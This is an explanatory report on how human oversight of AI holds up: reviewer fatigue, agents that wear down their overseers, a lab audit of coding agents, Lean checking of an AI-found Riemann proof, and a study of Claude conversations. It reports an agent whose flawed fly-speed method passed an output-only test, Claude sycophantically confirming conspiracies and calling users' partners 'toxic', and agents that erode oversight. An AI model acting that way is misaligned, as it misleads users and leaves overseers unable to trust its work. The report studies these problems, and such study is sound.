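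People are reviewing code less closely elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers seem to have less attention to give to all code, including code written without AI.

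### How agents may wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," and they blame the design of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. An agent often stops to ask its user for permission. The user nearly always says yes and eventually stops reading the requests. Meanwhile the agent does the work that would have kept the user's knowledge fresh, which leads to the out-of-the-loop problem.

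They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may produce more such summaries, which make it even easier to approve work without checking it.

This position paper has no new experiment, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. Its account of people approving requests without reading them draws on earlier studies and users' own reports. The evidence that AI erodes skill comes largely from people who used it for their own work, such as writing essays, and supervising an agent may affect skill differently.

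Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build several features into agents:

- **Friction.** Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or have to verify something before the agent takes a consequential step.
- **Fewer decisions.** The agent works within fixed limits and presents related changes together, and software checks whatever needs no human judgment.
- **Checks on the reviewer.** The system watches for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. It also plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

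Employers would train reviewers to recognise their own fatigue, make them take breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers would not benefit from approving a change, and nobody would have output targets that discourage careful checking. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a target, so a reviewer who delayed a doubtful change also slowed progress towards a target that management was watching.

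The case for some of these measures is stronger than for others. Planted errors would test review far more directly than reverts do, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Having to answer first did not help doctors in the heart-sounds trial. Friction also takes time, and reviewers whose workload has doubled have little to spare unless the company accepts fewer changes or hires more reviewers.

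One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real but does not rule out adaptation, because users might learn which requests deserve attention, provided they find out when they have approved something harmful.

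### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

Samir Passi, a co-author of the position paper, also did fieldwork with Ranjit Singh for the research institute Data & Society. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they describe a computational biology laboratory that tests whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

**Auditing afterwards.** One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those averages. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so an automatic test would have passed it. But when the researchers examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all of them. If five flies move at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres per second, using the third fly gives the correct average of 12, but using the first gives a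 result that is a third too low.

The fly case is direct evidence that checking only the output can miss a bad method. But finding such a mistake can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a separate study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher, Ryo, first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate. The graph quickly exposes a serious error but can miss a small one. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

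The laboratory examined its agents' work only after each run, so Passi and Singh's claim that live monitoring is harder than auditing rests on argument and other research. The argument is plausible because a live monitor has to interpret the same kind of record before the agent takes its next step.

**Steering** means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The researchers debated how much of the method to include in those instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but used more computing with detailed ones. Writing detailed instructions also required the scientists to work out much of the method themselves, which partly defeated the purpose of delegating.

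These researchers test agents for a living and probably check them more carefully than most users would. Their experience shows how mistakes can go unnoticed, but one laboratory's experience isn't enough to tell how common such mistakes are.

### How a small program checks a huge proof

The automatic test checked only the final numbers, so it accepted the fruit fly analysis. Mathematicians can check every step of a proof automatically.

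The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

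A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and accepts the step only if a fixed rule allows it. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 can illustrate this. S(*b*) means the number after *b*, so 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. The two rules of addition are *a* + 0 = *a* and *a* + S(*b*) = S(*a* + *b*).

1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), by the definition of 2.
2. 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1), by the second rule.
3. S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)), by the definition of 1 and the second rule.
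4. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by the first rule.
5. S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4.

A checker can compare each line with the rule without knowing why the author wrote that line. If line 4 replaced 2 + 0 with 3, no rule would allow that step, so the checker would reject the proof. Lean has more general rules but works on the same principle.

Computers can check even an enormous proof quickly. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, both on powerful machines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

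Nobody had to decide whether Claude was competent or honest, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author. Checking the proof takes far less ability than finding it, which avoids Bainbridge's impossible task. A proof written for people is much harder to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. An expert had been reading it for months before it went online, also on 20 November. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems.

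### Trusting the checker

Readers of a Lean proof still have to trust the checker. In July 2026, a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda, both of which had bugs. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Agreement between two checkers, as between people and machines, is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

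Lean's developers fixed bugs and added a proof checker called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that con-leche has been proved unable to accept a contradiction if the set theory behind that proof is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a mistake, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, Rust. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

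People therefore now trust a few much smaller programs instead of the proof's author. They can test those programs on many other proofs and reuse them for new ones.

### What people still had to check

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to confirm that the statement says what mathematicians mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as:

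for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

If Fermat's Last Theorem is stated in Lean for all natural numbers, it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI could validly disprove this version, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong. A mistake in the statement can also make a hard theorem trivial. If the statement required the exponent *n* to be both above 3 and below 3, no number would qualify, and it would be true regardless of its conclusion.

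The main statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. People also had to check the definition of the zeta function that this line uses, and experts had done so before Alpöge's proof appeared.

The exception for 1 shows what they were looking for. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the first version of the statement left out this exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The assigned value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm. If the value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

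People also had to check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A file could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A file could also redefine "Riemann hypothesis" to mean 1 = 1, so the Lean and Mathlib communities used two tools to confirm that the proof established Mathlib's original statement.

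For other theorems, people have much more to read. Buzzard's post describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups that needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. He also estimates that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

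A wrong definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that depends on it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Why most code has no complete statement to check

Programmers can write proofs that their code meets a specification, an exact list of what it must do. For a program that sorts numbers, "the output is in ascending order" is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Adding "the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input" fixes the problem. Someone can check those two requirements in seconds and leave a proof checker to verify the proof that the code meets them.

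Nobody can write such a complete list for an online shop. The shop has to reject stolen cards without turning away honest customers who make unusual purchases, follow changing tax rules, and make sense to first-time users. A proof would cover only the requirements someone had thought to write down. The fruit fly test had the same weakness, because it specified the right numbers but not the right method. As a specification grows to cover more cases, checking it can become almost as much work as reading the code.

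Most companies rely on tests, which run the program on selected examples. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Tests can miss errors on inputs that nobody tried. A proof covers every input, but it can't make up for a missing requirement.

Companies can use proofs for the parts of a program that have a clear requirement. A bank could prove that its software never lets one customer open another's account, and have people review the decisions that are harder to specify. Con-leche suits this method unusually well because its main requirement, never accepting a contradiction, is short.

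### Certain but not understood

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of the Riemann proof that is about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all six checkers he ran. At 100 lines an hour and 40 hours a week, one person could read it in about 19 weeks, although the lines may be much denser than that pace allows for, and a person could read them all without understanding the argument.

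With the help of several AI models, Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the proof in the usual language of number theory, but the draft still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. The full Lean proof has no such gaps, so mathematicians are sure of the result before they have a complete explanation they can read.

Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expects it to take years to distil the ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao ranks new proofs by how "digested" they are, with proofs that exist only in Lean as the least digested. Such proofs lack an explanation of why the theorem is true, which other people could learn from, teach and adapt.

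How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. A mathematician who only needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof can use it now. Someone who wants to extend the method to related functions has to know which ideas the proof depends on and where they might fail. Understanding also helps people check the next formal statement, as Buzzard and Ellenberg did with the value at 1. If mathematicians left all the proofs to AI, they might gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot a bad definition.

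Knowing that a proof is correct before understanding it also has advantages. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science. Someone who spends a year studying the Riemann proof also knows they won't discover a fatal error, a risk that Masullo's readers had to take. The shorter version appeared within five days, so AI may help people understand long proofs as well as produce them.

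A lack of understanding is more likely to cause harm with code than with proofs. A proved theorem needs no maintenance, but companies change their software all the time. A developer who doesn't know why an odd-looking line is in a payment system may delete the only thing that stops the system from charging customers twice. Companies therefore have a reason to keep people familiar with important code even if automated reviewers catch as many mistakes as people do.

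## How AI assistants should treat the judgment of their users

Nobody can require people to think for themselves before they ask an AI assistant whether to leave a partner, as a company can require its programmers to keep reading important code. How much people still think for themselves depends partly on how the assistant answers. It can pick an option, set out the arguments or ask what matters to the person, and its developer influences which of these it usually does.

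Many questions people ask an assistant are partly about facts and partly about what the person wants. An assistant may know much more than its user about how often an operation works, but the user is the better judge of how bad two months off work would be.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) summarises a study of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In the full paper, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for three kinds of distortion. Anthropic illustrates them with someone who is deciding whether to quit a job:

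- **Beliefs:** Claude gives the person a false idea of how well they would suit other jobs.
- **Values:** the person starts to put job titles or pay ahead of creative fulfilment, which they actually care about more.
- **Actions:** Claude drafts a cover letter that leaves out the person's real motives, and they send it as written.

A small model first filtered out conversations where these problems rarely arise, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of similar conversations.

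| Possible distortion | What counted as severe | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

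These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated as having a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. In a test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating could be that close and still confuse a moderate case with a severe one. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 77 would be rated severe for beliefs and 408 moderate. If one in ten of those moderate cases were really severe, the true number of severe cases would be about 118.

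Users mostly asked for the answers that worried the researchers. Some wanted Claude to confirm that they were the victims of a conspiracy, and it did so with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked whether they were in the wrong in an argument, and Claude called their partner "toxic" or "manipulative". In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for people to send, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying. Claude seldom invented facts. False beliefs more often arose because it agreed with what the user already suspected, a habit researchers call sycophancy.

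### Users liked many of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs up more often than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual distortion. Ratings fell below average if users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

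This is a problem for companies that train assistants on people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps to train an assistant. They wrote 360 conversations designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The replies it chose took over the user's judgment about as often as replies picked at random. The model did not make the problem much worse, but training an assistant to score well on it would not fix the problem either.

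Transcripts are weak evidence about harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in about one conversation in 2,100, and their actions in about one in 5,600, but found no such signs for values. The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a decision may never return to tell Claude. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person who asked for advice every night for a month.

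The study could also overstate Claude's influence, since it has no comparison group. Someone who regretted sending a message Claude wrote might have written a worse one alone, and someone who believed in a conspiracy might have found encouragement elsewhere. Anthropic suggests interviews and randomised trials to fill these gaps. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

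Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference itself as harmful. They consider losing a skill disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, work out what matters to them or act on it. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still reach the chosen port.

### Whether people catch a chatbot's wrong answers

Experiments can include the comparison group that the transcripts lack. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

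In the first of three experiments, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In a later experiment, the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy, even though participants earned money for right answers and learned how they had done.

People who rarely catch a chatbot's mistakes can still be better off with it. If *p* is the share of questions it gets right, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, having the chatbot raises accuracy when

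25 × *p* > 15 × (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 37.5%. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would gain 23 percentage points on average. The average hides how serious the remaining mistakes are, though, and the puzzles had no consequences outside the experiment.

People can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that can give the right answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Participants often left out important symptoms, and some missed a correct suggestion. Those chatbots are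 now old, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users.

Explanations give users only limited help in judging an assistant's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

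### Reasoning that users can see

Many assistants now produce a chain of thought, which is text that a model generates before its answer. This lets the model do more computation and often improves the answer. Users may see the text itself, a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "planning".

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a paper from November, argue that showing this text to users is risky. They present an argument based on earlier research and report no new data. Their argument has three steps:

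1. Text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence" resembles a person thinking, so users start to regard the system as something that can reason.
2. Users also tend to think of computers as precise and objective. Together, these impressions make the system look like an expert, and people defer to experts.
3. The text may not describe how the model actually reached its answer, so it is a poor reason to trust that answer.

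Lack and colleagues do not claim that visible reasoning always increases deference. They point out that people recognise that others can think, but would not ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. The evidence they cite also suggests that the effect depends on the user. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made members of the public more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it.

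One paper compares a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner finds out after every wash whether the prediction was right and soon learns how far to trust it. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, and few look for it. The paper cites research by Athena Chapekis and colleagues (2026), which found that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on a link to its sources.

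Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons. This goes too far if it includes reasons that the user can check. When an assistant says that a trial found no difference between two treatments, the user can look up the trial, and its findings do not depend on how the model arrived at its answer. Mathematicians could similarly rely on Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis because independent programs had checked every step in Lean. The argument is much stronger against a fluent account of the model's deliberations, which a user cannot verify.

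Even checkable reasons are useful only if someone checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust fell among people who opened the citations.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

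Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree that AI assistants should convey their confidence accurately. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if this means disagreeing with an official body, and should not give vague answers to avoid controversy. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) supports this aim. They found that people overestimated how accurate chatbots were, and that longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers any better. Rewording the explanations to match the model's actual confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

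**The right to decide.** If a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude considers bad, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the choice is theirs. The Model Spec takes a similar position on a user who wants to send an angry email. OpenAI says the model can point out that the user might regret it, but should not treat its own prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

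**Dependence.** Askell and Carlsmith accept any reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so Claude should just write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

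OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. Its *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool. The new version aims to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This covers a danger that the old aim could miss, which is that someone completely free to customise an assistant could still become unable to decide anything without it.

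**Warning and refusing.** Anthropic wants Claude to consider how likely and how serious a harm is, whether it can be undone, whether the person has consented to the risk and how vulnerable they are. A risk that falls only on a consenting adult usually calls for a warning. A serious risk to others can justify a refusal, and there are a few things Claude must never help with, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Claude should refuse openly rather than pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best. OpenAI also combines firm safety limits with attention to the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

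Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in that OpenAI relies on principles and rules, while Anthropic tries to give Claude a good character. That could matter for a user who asks the assistant every evening what to do and says they can't make decisions alone. Anthropic lets Claude infer that this dependence is not in the person's interest and adjust its help. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", so its model should raise the concern and let the user decide. Anthropic's approach could help someone who has not noticed a problem, but it could also lead Claude to misjudge a stranger's life from a few messages.

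Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. The conversations in Sharma and colleagues' main sample took place before Anthropic published the current constitution. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Dependence may be especially hard to detect because Anthropic's safeguards mostly work on one exchange at a time.

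### Choosing between two treatments

Suppose 100 people with the same knee problem each ask an assistant to choose between an operation and exercises. The better choice for each person is the one they would make if they knew the facts and had time to think. An assistant that answers immediately makes the better choice for 80 of them. It gets a medical fact wrong for ten and wrongly guesses the priorities of the other ten, for example by assuming someone can afford two months off work.

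The assistant could give only its verdict, or add reasons with links to the evidence. It could also ask about the person's work, worries and goals before recommending anything.

| Type of answer | Minutes per person | Wrong about facts | Wrong about priorities | Good advice rejected | Good choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Verdict with reasons, which the user only reads | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
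| Verdict with reasons, which the user checks | 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 89 |
| Questions first, then a verdict | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 88 |
| Questions and no verdict | 20 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 65 |

Reading the reasons takes two more minutes per person and leads to five more good choices per 100 people, because some people notice that the assistant has misunderstood what they want. That is 40 minutes of reading for each extra good choice. Checking the facts as well takes five hours for each further good choice, and asking questions first takes about four hours for each extra good choice compared with only reading the reasons. Four or five hours is worth spending to avoid the wrong operation, but it is far too long to spend on choosing a film.

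If hardly anyone opens the links, the result will be close to 85 good choices, however good the evidence is. The number could be lower if the explanation mainly makes people trust the verdict. The assistant could make checking quicker by saying which fact it is least sure of, so the user looks up one claim instead of ten.

The questions resemble cognitive forcing, which had disappointing results with doctors. The doctors had to make a diagnosis, which the AI often did better, while these questions ask users for their own priorities, which the assistant would otherwise have to guess. This also fits the total-evidence view, since both sides contribute what they know best. But an assistant that made the patient estimate the operation's success rate before revealing it would take up time and might anchor the patient to a bad guess.

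### Whether it is paternalistic to hold back an answer

In the last row of the table, the assistant asks good questions but withholds its recommendation, perhaps so that people keep practising their own judgment. Twenty-three fewer people make a good choice than when it also gives its recommendation. The obvious objection is that withholding it is paternalistic. Adults may have good reasons not to practise a skill, and someone in pain did not ask to be taught how to make decisions. A doctor who knew which treatment was better and kept quiet for the patient's own good would be behaving badly.

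One reply is that users can choose. An assistant could offer one mode that gives answers directly and another that makes the user try first. A student might use the first for train times and the second for mathematics. The assistant then withholds an answer only because the user has asked it to, as a friend might when asked not to give away a crossword solution.

This reply works well for people who know what they want to learn, but many people never change a default setting, so the developer still chooses for them. The thumbs-up ratings also suggest that people can like an answer in the moment and regret it later. People who have come to depend on an assistant may also be the least likely to turn on a mode that makes them think.

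An assistant's default response could depend on what is at stake. For a factual question, it should normally just answer. For a decision that depends on the user's values, it could ask one or two questions, which the user can skip, and then give a recommendation. It should also say that it is willing to give its opinion, so that the user doesn't mistake its questions for ignorance. Sharma and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, the user's immediate safety should come before encouraging independent judgment.

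People can change their minds about how much help they want. A student who asks for only hints on Sunday may want the full solution on Thursday night. The assistant can remind the student of the earlier request, but if the student still wants the solution, refusing would enforce an old preference over a new one. A student who wants to be held to the earlier request could give a teacher control of the assistant's settings until the exam.

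Protecting other people can be a better reason to insist that users practice without AI than protecting the users themselves. A hospital that makes trainee doctors work without an AI assistant for part of the week is protecting patients who may need those doctors when the system fails. The trainees may find the rule annoying, but it is hardly paternalistic, because it is not mainly for their own good.
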